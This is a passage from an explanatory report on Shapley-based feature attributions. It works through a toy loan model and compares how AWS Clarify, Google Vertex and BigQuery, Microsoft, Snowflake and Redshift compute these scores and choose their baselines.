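# The Trustworthiness of Shapley-Based Explanations in Commercial AI Platforms

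## What a Shapley explanation is

A Shapley explanation is a set of numbers that divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among its inputs. Each input gets a number, positive if it raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it, and the numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and a reference prediction. The method comes from game theory, where the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s as a way to divide what a group earns by cooperating.

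Cloud providers have built the calculation into the services customers use to train and run models. Snowflake's documentation page *Model Explainability* illustrates the result with house prices. The average house costs $100,000, and the model predicts $250,000 for a particular one. The explanation attributes $50,000 to the house's size, $75,000 to its beachside location and $50,000 to its three bedrooms, and subtracts $25,000 because the house does not allow pets. These amounts add up to $150,000, the difference between the prediction and the average.

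Lending is a more consequential use. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the explanation service that Amazon launched in December 2020, and lists the people involved in a loan who often need to know the reasons for a model's prediction: loan officers, customer service staff, compliance officers and end users. Whether one number per input can serve them all depends on what the number is. For a small model, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

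### A loan model

A trained model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. A lender keeps its examples in a table (hence "tabular data"), with one row for each past applicant and one column for each thing the lender knows about them, such as income or existing debt, plus a column for whether they repaid. The columns used as inputs to the function are its features. During training, the computer adjusts the function until its outputs match the known outcomes reasonably well. The lender can then enter a new applicant's features and get a prediction, which is a number.

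Take a toy model with three features, each of which can only be 0 or 1:

Score = 50 + 20·income + 10·history − 30·debt·(1 − income)

Income is 1 for a high income, history is 1 for a clean repayment record, and debt is 1 for heavy existing debts. Everyone starts at 50 points. A high income adds 20 and a clean record adds 10. Heavy debt subtracts 30, but only for people with a low income.

Without its last term, the toy model would be linear, and explaining it would not require game theory because each feature's coefficient would show its effect. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that this approach fails for the types of model now most widely used, tree ensembles and deep networks, because they perform too many operations for anyone to find a feature's role by inspecting the parameters. Even the toy model is hard to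 explain feature by feature, because its 30-point penalty comes from debt and low income jointly, and a list with one number per feature has no separate entry for a joint effect.

An attribution is the number that an explanation assigns to a feature. A local explanation gives the attributions for one prediction, and a global explanation summarises them over many. Amazon Web Services' *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values*, the page that introduces Clarify's scores to customers, uses college admissions as an example. The global scores could help determine whether grades or SAT results counted for more in the model's predictions overall, and the local scores could help determine how much each counted in the decision about one student. Analysts usually calculate a feature's global score by averaging the absolute values of its local attributions over many rows, so a fault in the local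 scores can carry over into the global one.

### The formula and its properties

In Shapley's setting, players can form coalitions, and a function v gives the amount v(S) that a coalition S can win on its own. The problem is how to share the winnings when all the players join together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the solution as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If the players enter a room one at a time, in random order, each arrival changes what the players in the room can win, and that change is the new player's marginal contribution for that order. A player's Shapley value is the average of their marginal contributions over all orders.

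One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves, where a pair sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless. Suppose one player has a right glove and two players have a left glove each. The player with the right glove adds $1 unless they arrive first, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so their value is about 67 cents. The other two get about 17 cents each. Under pure competition, the price of a left glove would drop to zero because there are more left gloves than right ones. Under Shapley's rule, the players with left gloves still get something because a pair needs a left glove.

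Written as a formula, the value of player i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum Σ runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, including the empty one. M is the number of players and |S| the number of players in S. The exclamation mark is the factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first bracket is a weight, and it comes from counting orders: M players can arrive in M! orders, and in |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! of them the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before i. The weights for any one player add up to 1.

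Four properties single this rule out among all possible ways of dividing:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between what everybody wins together and what the empty coalition wins.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, a player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the two.

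Only the Shapley value has all four properties. In this sense, Snowflake can write that the approach "ensures fairness in attributing importance", but this fairness is between features and has no bearing on whether the model treats applicants fairly.

### From games to models

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko brought the idea to machine learning in papers published in 2010 and 2014, according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*. Wide adoption came later, after Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed a framework called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and released an open-source library of the same name. By October 2025, their paper had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar.

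Lundberg and Lee observed that six existing explanation methods had the same form, a starting value plus one number for each feature present. They then set out three conditions for choosing the numbers. Local accuracy, which is the same as efficiency, requires the starting value and the attributions to add up to the prediction. Missingness requires an attribution of zero for any feature absent from the input. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition. Lundberg and Lee concluded that only the Shapley values meet all three conditions, and that methods not based on them therefore violate local accuracy or consistency.

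In a Shapley explanation, the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. Hardt and colleagues give the same formula for Clarify. Someone first has to build a game from the model, because a model is not itself a game, as Chen and colleagues stress. The formula needs v(S), the model's prediction when it has only the features in S, for every coalition S of features. Most models cannot make these predictions because they require a value for every feature, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes. A loan model with an empty income field, for example, typically returns an error or treats the blank as information.

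One early method handled absent features by training a separate model for every subset of features, which is impractical for more than a handful. Absent features are usually given substitute values instead. The simplest source is a baseline, a single reference row that supplies values for the absent features while those in the coalition keep the applicant's values. The alternative is background data, a set of reference rows over which the prediction is averaged. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features, then approximated it by filling in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones.

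The four properties determine a single division once v is fixed, but they do not determine which v to use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists published methods that all compute Shapley values but disagree because each defines its game differently. Even within one method, changing the baseline can change the attributions completely.

### The loan example in full

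An applicant has a low income (income = 0), a clean record (history = 1) and heavy debts (debt = 1). The model gives this applicant a score of 50 + 0 + 10 − 30 = 30. The baseline is a person with a high income, a clean record and no heavy debts (1, 1, 0), who scores 50 + 20 + 10 − 0 = 80. The explanation has to account for the difference of −50 between the applicant's score and the baseline.

With three features there are eight coalitions. For each one, the features in it take the applicant's values and the rest take the baseline's.

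| Features taken from the applicant | Row given to the model (income, history, debt) | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 0) | 80 |
| income | (0, 1, 0) | 60 |
| history | (1, 1, 0) | 80 |
| debt | (1, 1, 1) | 80 |
| income, history | (0, 1, 0) | 60 |
| income, debt | (0, 1, 1) | 30 |
| history, debt | (1, 1, 1) | 80 |
| all three | (0, 1, 1) | 30 |

The weight is 1/3 when a feature joins the empty coalition, 1/6 when it joins one other feature, and 1/3 when it joins both others.

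Income can join nothing, history, debt, or history and debt, in that order:

1/3·(60 − 80) + 1/6·(60 − 80) + 1/6·(30 − 80) + 1/3·(30 − 80) = −35

Debt can join nothing, history, income, or income and history:

1/3·(80 − 80) + 1/6·(80 − 80) + 1/6·(30 − 60) + 1/3·(30 − 60) = −15

History changes nothing in any coalition, so its attribution is 0. The three add up to −50, as efficiency demands.

Picturing the features as players entering a room gives the same result. In half of the orders, income switches to the applicant's value first and lowers the output by 20 points, and debt then lowers it by a further 30. In the other half, debt switches first and changes nothing, because the row still has the baseline's high income, and income then lowers the output by 50. Income's average is −35 (from −20 and −50), and debt's is −15 (from −30 and 0).

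The four properties also give these figures without any averaging. The model is the sum of two pieces, 50 + 20·income + 10·history and −30·debt·(1 − income). In the first piece, only income makes a difference between the baseline and the applicant, so history and debt are null players and income gets the full −20. The second piece is 0 until income and debt have both switched, and then it is −30. The two features have identical roles in it, so by symmetry each gets −15. By additivity, the totals are −35 for income, −15 for debt and 0 for history. Every game can be split into pieces like these, each of which is nonzero only when a certain group of players is complete, so the four properties allow no other rule.

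That argument needs symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee left it off their list because they wrongly held that it follows from consistency. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample, and van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gave another with full proofs. Both use a rule that fixes one order of the features in advance instead of averaging over orders. In the loan example, always switching income before debt would yield −20 and −30. That rule satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but its split of a joint effect depends on an arbitrary order. Van Batenburg also found that the weights in Lundberg and Lee's main theorem are wrong as printed. In one small example, they make the attributions add up to 1 instead of 2. The classic formula elsewhere in Lundberg and Lee's paper has the right weights. The uniqueness theorem holds once the weights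 are corrected and a suitable form of symmetry is restored.

The model uses history even though history gets a zero here. A clean record is worth 10 points, but the applicant and the baseline both have one, so history is a null player in this game. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the game with the model. Shapley explanations always satisfy the properties for the game, but they do not necessarily show what the model does with a feature.

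### Four things "trustworthy" can mean

Suppose a cloud service returns −35, −15 and 0 for this applicant. People who call that output trustworthy may mean quite different things, and evidence that it is trustworthy in one sense can be useless for showing that it is trustworthy in another.

They may mean that the service's number equals what the formula gives for the chosen v. In this example, eight predictions are enough to compute it exactly. But the number of coalitions doubles with every added feature and exceeds a thousand trillion at 50 features, so services that treat the model as a black box estimate the scores from a sample. Adding up the attributions is a weak check on the result, because the fixed-order figures of −20 and −30 also add up to −50.

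They may mean that a second run would give the same answer. The full calculation has no randomness and always returns −35, but an estimate from random samples can vary between runs. In an example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), two runs of one estimator on the same model and the same adverse credit prediction produced top-three lists with no feature in common. The model was confident in that prediction. Repeatability doesn't prove that an estimate is correct, because a program that starts from the same random seed will reproduce a bad estimate exactly.

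The applicant probably wants to know what would raise the score, and a Shapley attribution can be correct and repeatable without showing that. Clearing the debts would add 30 points and moving to a high income would add 50, but the attributions for debt and income are 15 and 35 in size. They correctly divide the gap between this applicant and one particular baseline, but a reader who takes them for the gains from changing each feature will underestimate both.

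Finally, people may mean that those who see the scores make better decisions with them. For example, a loan officer might catch more of the model's errors, or an applicant might pay off the right debt. Only a study of people can establish this. Lundberg and Lee ran two small ones, with 30 and 52 participants. In one, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with either fever or cough alone and 2 for a patient with both, and participants divided the 2 between the symptoms. In the other, they split $5 among three men who had earned it through the best of their individual quiz results. The participants' answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with two rival methods. This is evidence that SHAP divides credit the way people do in simple cases, but neither study asked participants to make a decision using the scores.

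## How cloud platforms package Shapley explanations

Explaining the toy loan model took eight predictions and a little arithmetic. A cloud service does this calculation for its customers, who provide a model and some data and get back scores in a file, a chart or a database table. The customer or the provider must still choose which rows stand in for absent features, how many coalitions to try and which scores to keep. The provider's defaults apply to any choice the customer doesn't make.

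Amazon SageMaker Clarify is the easiest of these services to examine because the engineers who built it published a paper on its design and first months of use.

### One request through Clarify

Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers build, train and run models on SageMaker, and its Clarify component explains predictions and measures bias. Hardt and colleagues print a sample request for a credit model. They trained the model on a public set of 1,000 German credit applications using XGBoost, a widely used program that builds ensembles of decision trees.

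The customer supplies the dataset and a configuration file. The sample file specifies the model, the column with the known outcomes, the type of machine to use and some bias measures to compute. Its explanation section has only three settings: the location of a baseline file, the number of samples (3,000) and the way to combine local scores into global ones (the average of their absolute values).

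AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify* sets out the steps that follow:

1. Clarify checks the inputs and settings.
2. It starts a temporary server with a copy of the customer's model, which AWS calls a shadow endpoint.
3. It loads the dataset.
4. It sends rows to the temporary server and collects the predictions.
5. It calculates the bias measures and the attributions.
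6. It deletes the temporary server.
7. It writes the results to the customer's storage.

Explanation jobs use a temporary server because, as Hardt and colleagues explain, they send so many requests that they could slow down the model serving customers and would distort the statistics collected about it. The separate server adds some delay, because every prediction has to travel over the network.

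Clarify sends the model many requests because it uses Kernel SHAP, an estimator that works on any model by querying it. For each row it explains, Kernel SHAP samples coalitions and builds a synthetic row for every pairing of a sampled coalition with a baseline row, as in the table for the toy model. It then fits a weighted linear formula to the model's predictions for those rows, and the formula's coefficients are the estimated attributions. With 3,000 sampled coalitions and one baseline row, explaining all 1,000 German applications takes three million predictions.

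AWS's *Configure and create an endpoint* gives the number of samples Clarify uses to explain live predictions when customers don't set one. For n features, it is 2n + 2,048 or 2ⁿ − 2, whichever is smaller. The second figure is the number of possible coalitions, excluding the empty and full ones. With 10 features, Clarify uses 1,022 samples, which covers every coalition. With 20 features, it uses 2,088, or about one coalition in 500. A customer whose model grows from 10 features to 20 therefore goes from a complete calculation to a small sample without changing any setting.

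Clarify saves its results in several files, which AWS's *Analysis Results* describes. One contains the global scores and the average prediction for the baseline rows. Another is a notebook with a bar chart of up to ten features with the highest global scores. Customers can also view the results in SageMaker Studio Classic, a web-based workspace for building models. If the customer supplied no baseline, Clarify generates one from the dataset and saves it in a separate file.

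According to AWS's *Analysis Configuration Files*, Clarify omits local scores unless the customer requests them, in which case it saves them in a separate file with one row per applicant. The sample request does not include this option, so under the current defaults Clarify would return only one average per feature and no explanation for any individual applicant. Because the average is of absolute values, it would not show whether the feature tended to raise or lower the predictions. The sample request also lacks a random seed, and AWS warns that without one, the scores may differ slightly each time the same job runs.

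Clarify can also explain predictions live. According to AWS's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify*, an application sends a case to the model's server and gets the prediction and attributions back together. The customer can restrict explanations to certain cases, such as those with a predicted probability above 0.5. Live requests have a time limit, and if Clarify cannot finish within it, AWS suggests using fewer baseline rows or samples. Both changes reduce the quality of the explanation, because fewer baseline rows change the comparison and fewer samples make the estimate rougher.

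### Designing for customers who are not experts

Before Clarify, AWS customers who wanted explanations often had to leave their usual tools, write code to combine open-source packages, and collect screenshots by hand for compliance teams and auditors. They also complained about long running times. Hardt and colleagues drew three aims from conversations with these customers. Clarify should work across industries, model types and stages of a model's life. It should handle large datasets and models with billions of parameters. Customers should be able to use it with little code and without being "experts in fairness and explainability, or even in ML".

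Clarify uses Kernel SHAP because its developers wanted wide coverage. Kernel SHAP needs only a model's predictions, so a single implementation covers nearly everything that customers run on SageMaker. Hardt and colleagues also cite the theory behind Shapley values, and benchmarks in which Kernel SHAP did better than LIME, a rival method that fits a simple model around each prediction. They acknowledge that Tree SHAP, which works from the structure of decision trees, is more efficient but cannot handle other models. Clarify estimates the German credit model's scores from 3,000 samples, but because that model is an ensemble of trees, Tree SHAP could have computed them without sampling any coalitions.

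In the first few months after the launch, 64% of Clarify jobs computed feature importance and the other 36% computed bias measures. About a third of the explanation jobs monitored models already in use to detect changes in the ranking of features. AutoPilot, a SageMaker tool that builds and tunes models automatically and has included Clarify since March 2021, generated 54% of the explanation jobs. AutoPilot also fills in Clarify's configuration, so software chose the settings for most of these explanations, although AWS's *SageMaker Clarify explainability with SageMaker AI Autopilot* lists audits and regulatory requirements among their uses.

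Automatic configuration, along with better documentation and tools, helped cut the failure rate of Clarify jobs by 75%. Hardt and colleagues also measured speed and cost, using enlarged copies of the German data. Explaining 1,000 applications on one machine took 16 minutes and cost 13 cents. Explaining 100,000 took 811 minutes and cost $6.43. Doubling the machines cut the time to 197 minutes, partly because the new version of the software also used processor cores that the old one had left idle. Most customers' jobs were far smaller. Half finished within 5 minutes, and 99% within 103.

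This is good evidence that the service was fast, cheap and reliable in the engineering sense, but not that its explanations were trustworthy in other senses. Hardt and colleagues did not report how close the scores came to exact Shapley values, or whether customers understood them without expertise, as intended.

Hardt and colleagues' biggest lesson about usability was that they could not rely on documentation. Early customers wrote the configuration file by hand, and some made formatting errors. Others named the wrong column or label, which is worse because a well-formed file can still specify the wrong measurement. AWS then added menus for choosing the column. Clarify also tries to infer whether a file has a header row and whether a feature is numeric or categorical. This is convenient for most customers, but Hardt and colleagues admit that it works badly for some.

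Two customer cases in the paper show how customers pass on the scores after Clarify writes them to storage. In one, Zopa, a British lender, used Clarify on a fraud model with several dozen features. Its data scientists reported the features that contributed most to each suspicious application to an underwriter. The underwriter therefore worked from the data scientists' selection of scores, a step removed from the baseline and sample count used to compute them.

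The other customer, the German football league DFL, had a model that estimates the chance that a shot will become a goal. Angle and distance to the goal had the highest scores overall. The model gave a goal by Borussia Dortmund's Jadon Sancho in January 2020 an 18% chance, about twice the average, and for that shot other features had the highest scores, including pressure from defenders. Hardt and colleagues find this convincing because Sancho had run onto a pass behind the whole defence and gone round the goalkeeper. This check is sensible but weak, because quite different sets of scores could have fitted the same story.

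### Google's two services

Google Cloud offers explanations in Vertex AI, its machine learning platform (named Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in newer documentation), and in BigQuery, its data warehouse. Unlike Clarify, each service uses different algorithms for different models.

Vertex Explainable AI has three attribution methods, and Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* lists the types of model each one suits. One of them, sampled Shapley, works on any model. As in the toy example, it averages each feature's contributions over the orders in which features can join, but it tries only a limited number of orders, which Google calls paths. Google recommends it for models that contain decision trees, and uses it for the tabular models that customers build with AutoML, a tool that automates training.

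Google recommends integrated gradients for neural networks. This method moves the input in small steps along a straight line from the baseline to the actual case, and measures at each step how sensitive the prediction is to each feature. A feature's attribution is its average sensitivity along the line, multiplied by the difference between its actual value and its baseline value. Sampled Shapley also works on neural networks, but takes more computation than necessary. Integrated gradients cannot handle tree ensembles, because the predictions of a tree ensemble change in jumps and have no usable gradient.

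The third method, XRAI, is for images. It runs integrated gradients twice, once against a black image and once against a white one, divides the picture into regions, and ranks the regions by how much attribution their pixels received. The user sees highlighted areas of the image instead of a list of numbers. Google recommends plain integrated gradients for low-contrast images such as X-rays.

Google Cloud configures explanations automatically for AutoML tabular models, but customers with their own models must choose a method. If they choose sampled Shapley, they must also set the number of paths, from 1 to 50. Google suggests 25 if they are unsure. Customers can also specify a baseline; otherwise, Google chooses one.

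A customer who requests an explanation from Vertex gets the prediction, an attribution for each feature, the model's output for the baseline and an estimate of the approximation error. Google Cloud advises customers to consider changing the settings if the error exceeds 0.05. It gives similar advice if the outputs for the case and the baseline differ by less than 0.05, presumably because that leaves little for the attributions to divide. AWS, by contrast, lists no error estimate for SHAP scores among Clarify's output files. Google Cloud also warns in *Feature attributions for classification and regression* that attributions "could change dramatically" when the number of paths increases. Its table of global importance, which uses percentages, does not show this sensitivity.

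BigQuery ML lets analysts train models and explain their predictions with database queries. The function ML.EXPLAIN_PREDICT returns local attributions along with the predictions, and ML.GLOBAL_EXPLAIN returns global ones for the evaluation data. Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview* lists the algorithm for each type of model:

- Linear and logistic regression: each feature's weight times its value, after rescaling the features to a common standard.
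- Boosted trees and random forests: Tree SHAP, or a faster and simpler approximation.
- Neural networks: integrated gradients.
- AutoML models: sampled Shapley, with global scores only.

Customers can also register a BigQuery model in Vertex and have it explained there, but this can change the algorithm. BigQuery explains a boosted-tree model with Tree SHAP, which computes exact scores, while Vertex uses sampled Shapley, which estimates them from at most 50 paths. The two sets of scores can therefore differ for the same model and applicant, and a reader who saw only the scores could not tell why.

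Google deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027, according to Google Cloud's list of Vertex AI deprecations. The list does not include BigQuery ML's own explain functions, and Google's overview of those functions had no deprecation notice in August 2026, so explanations that run inside BigQuery appear to be unaffected by the shutdown. This is less certain for AutoML models, because BigQuery's scores for them come from sampled Shapley, and Google has not said whether that calculation depends on Vertex Explainable AI.

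### Microsoft, Snowflake and Redshift

Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard, part of Azure Machine Learning, presents Shapley attributions alongside other tools. According to Microsoft, the dashboard trains a LightGBM tree model to imitate the customer's model, then applies the SHAP library's tree explainer to this surrogate rather than to the customer's model itself. Users can view the attributions for the whole model, for one row of data, or for a cohort such as a demographic group.

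The same dashboard has tools for analysing errors, fairness and causal effects, and one that searches for small changes to a row that would reverse the prediction. In Microsoft's example, an applicant called Taylor would have got a loan if they had earned $10,000 more a year and had two fewer open credit cards. A user who sees this tool and the Shapley scores on one screen is less likely to use the scores as advice on how to change the outcome, provided the user understands why the two differ.

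Microsoft intends the dashboard for data scientists, product managers, risk officers and people who review models with regulators. Customers can export its findings as a PDF scorecard and attach it to compliance reports. The dashboard accepts only models that follow the conventions of scikit-learn, a standard Python library, and it displays at most 5,000 rows, so customers with more data have to pick a subset first. It excludes AutoML models, whose owners may know least about how their models work. Microsoft's documentation of the dashboard's explanations had no retirement notice in March 2026.

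Snowflake, a cloud data company, builds explanations into the registry where customers store their models. A supported model gets a method called explain, which uses the SHAP library to return a Shapley value for each feature of each row the customer passes to it. Snowflake turns this on by default for models from scikit-learn and three tree-model libraries (XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM). Customers can supply up to 1,000 rows of background data when they register a model. Some tree models can be explained without it because their structure keeps a record of their training data, but Snowflake says background data makes explanations more accurate for all models.

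Customers supply the background data through a parameter called sample_input_data, a name that doesn't indicate its role in explanations. A customer could easily enter the first thousand rows of a table to show the input format, and thereby choose the applicants with whom everyone else will be compared. The choice is also hard to revise because registered versions of a model cannot change. A customer who wants to add explanations to an older version has to register a new one.

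Amazon Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, gives customers the fewest choices. AWS's *EXPLAIN_MODEL function* describes a command that takes only a model's name. The command works for XGBoost models. AWS prepares the explanation after training, so a customer who runs the command too early gets a status message. The finished report contains global Kernel SHAP scores and an expected value, in the same layout as Clarify's results file. In AWS's example, a model that predicts which telephone customers will leave, an international plan scores 3.34 and the phone number 0.07. The report has no local scores, so it cannot explain why the model expects a particular customer to leave.

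### Who makes the choices

| Service | Algorithm | Who sets the comparison data | What the user sees | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SageMaker Clarify | Kernel SHAP | The customer, or Clarify if the customer does not | Global scores, a chart of up to ten features, and local scores on request | Closed to new customers since 30 July 2026 |
| Google Vertex Explainable AI | Sampled Shapley, integrated gradients or XRAI, depending on the model | The customer, or Google if the customer does not; automatic for AutoML tabular models | Local attributions, baseline output and approximation error; global importance for AutoML tabular models | Deprecated; shutdown on 16 March 2027 |
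| Google BigQuery ML | Tree SHAP, integrated gradients, linear Shapley values or sampled Shapley, depending on the model | Google's overview lists no customer setting | Query results with local or global scores | Available; not on the list of Vertex AI deprecations |
| Microsoft Responsible AI dashboard | SHAP's tree explainer on a surrogate model | Microsoft's overview lists no customer setting | Interactive charts for the model, a cohort or one row, and a PDF scorecard | No retirement notice as of March 2026 |
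| Snowflake explain | SHAP library | The customer; optional for some tree models | One score per feature for each row | Preview release as of January 2026 |
| Amazon Redshift EXPLAIN_MODEL | Kernel SHAP | AWS; the command has no setting for it | Global scores and an expected value | Available as of July 2026 |

The platforms share much of their underlying software. AWS states in *Clarify availability change*, its notice closing the service to new customers, that Clarify runs on the SHAP library. Snowflake also uses SHAP, and Microsoft uses its tree explainer. The services differ mainly in what the providers have built around the library, much of which consists of default settings.

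Some platforms give customers information about the default baseline. Clarify saves the baseline it generated, so customers can check whether its rows are a sensible comparison. Vertex returns the model's output for the baseline, which at least shows the value the attributions start from. Redshift's expected value is less informative because the command does not return the rows behind it. A bank employee who queries Redshift for a model's most important features gets a ranking in seconds but would need to ask AWS which customers were compared with which.

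## The comparison data behind each score

A model needs a value in every field, so an explanation service replaces absent features with values from a baseline or background data. The attributions then explain why the model's output for an applicant differs from its output for the people in that comparison data. Using different people changes the attributions, even if the model and the applicant stay the same.

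In the toy loan model, the applicant with a low income, a clean record and heavy debts scores 30, and the first baseline was a high earner who scores 80. A second possible baseline is (0, 0, 0), a person with a low income, no clean record and no heavy debts. This person scores 50, so the difference to explain is only −20 points. Income gets 0, because the applicant and the baseline both have low incomes. History gets +10, because a clean record adds 10 points in every coalition. Debt gets −30, because the penalty applies in full to anyone with a low income.

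| Comparison | Its score | Income | History | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean record, no heavy debts (1, 1, 0) | 80 | −35 | 0 | −15 | −50 |
| Low income, no clean record, no heavy debts (0, 0, 0) | 50 | 0 | +10 | −30 | −20 |
| Background data with one row of each | 65 | −17.5 | +5 | −22.5 | −35 |

Income is the main reason for the applicant's low score when the baseline is the high earner, but when the baseline is the low earner, the main reason is debt and income plays no part. Both sets of numbers are exact Shapley values for the same prediction, but each explains the applicant's difference from a different baseline. A loan officer who sees one set without its baseline cannot tell which difference it explains.

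With background data, the attributions are averaged over the reference rows, so they depend on the mix of rows. In the example, debt ranks first if the two kinds of row are equally common, but income ranks first once more than 60% of the rows resemble the high earner. The lender's choice of sample can therefore determine the main reason given for a refusal, which matters wherever the law requires the lender to state one.

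Pliatsika, in *We need to explain our explanations*, shows that changing the reference group shifts the sum of the attributions by exactly the difference between the two groups' average predictions (here, 80 − 50 = 30). The individual attributions follow no such rule, and their signs can flip. In one of Pliatsika's examples, a student's B+ is a shortfall when compared with the grades of students who got an A+, and a surplus when compared with those of students who failed. Another example is a 75-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years. His age would probably dominate an explanation that compares him with the general population, so a doctor may learn more from a comparison with other men his age.

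### What the services use by default

AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* calls the choice of baseline "crucial". If a customer doesn't provide one, Clarify builds it from the input dataset with K-means or, if the data include categories, K-prototypes. Both algorithms group similar rows into clusters and represent each cluster by its centre, so the baseline only approximates the full dataset.

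The input dataset is whatever the customer submitted for analysis, and it may not represent any wider population. If a lender submits only refused applications, each applicant is compared with a typical refused applicant. If the centre of that group were (0, 1, 1), the applicant in the example would match it exactly and every attribution would be 0.

For customers who want to choose their own comparison data, AWS suggests an average row as one option, with the mean or median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical feature. An average row can describe a person who doesn't exist. Suppose everyone in the lender's data has a clean record, half have a low income and heavy debts, and the other half have a high income and no heavy debts. The two groups score 30 and 80, so the average score is 55. The average row has an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.5, and the model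 scores it 62.5. In a linear model, the average row's score would equal the average score. Here, an explanation that uses the average row starts 7.5 points higher than one that uses the average score.

The other option is a baseline that suits a particular question. In AWS's example, a customer wants to compare a rejected college applicant with applicants from a similar demographic background. AWS also suggests, as do Sundararajan and Najmi, giving the baseline the applicant's own values for features that nobody can act on, such as age. Only features the applicant could change can then receive nonzero scores, which is useful to someone who wants to reapply. But age will score zero however heavily the model relies on it, so anyone who checks the scores for age discrimination needs to know that the zero came from the baseline.

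Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* has the same problem in its statement that an attribution "merely shows that the model is or is not using the feature". In the loan example, history scores 0 against the first baseline although the model uses it. On the same page, Google advises customers to choose a meaningful baseline, "relevant to the question you're asking of the model", and warns that attributions might change significantly with a different one. This advice is better, but it excludes AutoML models.

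Snowflake describes background data as a representative sample and tells customers to keep it consistent when they compare scores across datasets. If an analyst computes scores for last year's applicants using last year's sample and for this year's applicants using a new one, the scores can change even if the model treats both groups identically.

The comparison group is hard to describe for the tree models that Snowflake can explain without background data. Sundararajan and Najmi found it unclear what an early version of Tree SHAP assumed about the data, and Lundberg told them by email that the assumption was "the distribution generated by the tree". A customer who supplies background data for such a model at least knows which rows are in it.

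### Two ways to fill a gap

Even when everyone agrees on the reference rows, there are two ways to use them. Interventional filling takes the missing values from the reference rows regardless of the applicant's other features. Conditional filling takes only values that fit what is already known about the applicant. In symbols:

Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

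f is the model, x_S stands for the applicant's values of the features in coalition S, X_rest for values of the other features taken from the data, and E for an average. The bar in the second line means "given that", so the average there covers only people who share the applicant's values for S. The two lines are equal if the features are statistically independent, which they rarely are in real data.

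Suppose a lender's table has two columns, income and home ownership. Half the people have high incomes and own homes, and the other half have low incomes and don't. The model ignores home ownership and scores each person 50 + 20·income, where income is 1 if high and 0 if low. An applicant with a high income and a home scores 70, and the average score is 60.

| Features known | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
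|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 60 |
| income | 70 | 70 |
| home ownership | 60 | 70 |
| both | 70 | 70 |

The two columns differ only when home ownership is known and income is not. Interventional filling draws incomes from the whole table, where half are low, so the average stays at 60. Conditional filling draws only from homeowners, who all have high incomes, so the average is 70. The interventional scores are therefore +10 for income and 0 for home ownership. The conditional scores are +5 for each, so home ownership gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

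Interventional filling has a different drawback. To get its 60, it had to run the model on homeowners with a low income, who don't appear in the data. This did no harm here because the model ignores home ownership, but it can do harm with the first loan model. Suppose nobody in the lender's records has both a high income and heavy debts. A second model that subtracts 30 points for heavy debt at any income, 50 + 20·income + 10·history − 30·debt, would then give every person on record the same score as the first, so no test on those records could tell the two models apart.

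Their interventional explanations still differ. Against the baseline (1, 1, 0), the original model's attributions are −35 for income and −15 for debt, and the second model's are −20 and −30. The main reason changes from income to debt because the models give different outputs for the row (1, 1, 1), a heavily indebted high earner, which has never appeared in either model's data. Conditional filling never creates that row and gives the two models identical explanations.

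Whether this is a strength depends on what the explanation is for. The two models are different functions, and their outputs would differ considerably for the first high earner with heavy debts who applies. Someone who wants to know what the software does may want to see that difference, but someone asking what set this applicant apart from previous ones would probably regard it as noise.

### The dispute over correlated features

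Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling, but their software approximated it with interventional filling. As Chen and colleagues recount in their 2022 review, later researchers developed each version into a separate approach. Several have argued that one of the two is a mistake.

Sundararajan and Najmi, who both worked at Google, object to conditional scores because these scores can credit features the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model on ten features of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The fitted model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven features had nonzero conditional scores, but their scores against a baseline were zero. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that in a fairness review, conditional scores may suggest that a model is sensitive to a feature the company has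 kept out of it.

Their second objection is practical. The most direct way to calculate a conditional score keeps only the training rows that match the applicant on the known features. With continuous features such as exact income, often no other row matches, so fixing any single feature leaves only the applicant. The first feature in each order then gets the entire difference, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model. Counting near matches avoids this, but the scores in the diabetes example changed with the definition of "near", and Sundararajan and Najmi saw no clear way to choose a definition.

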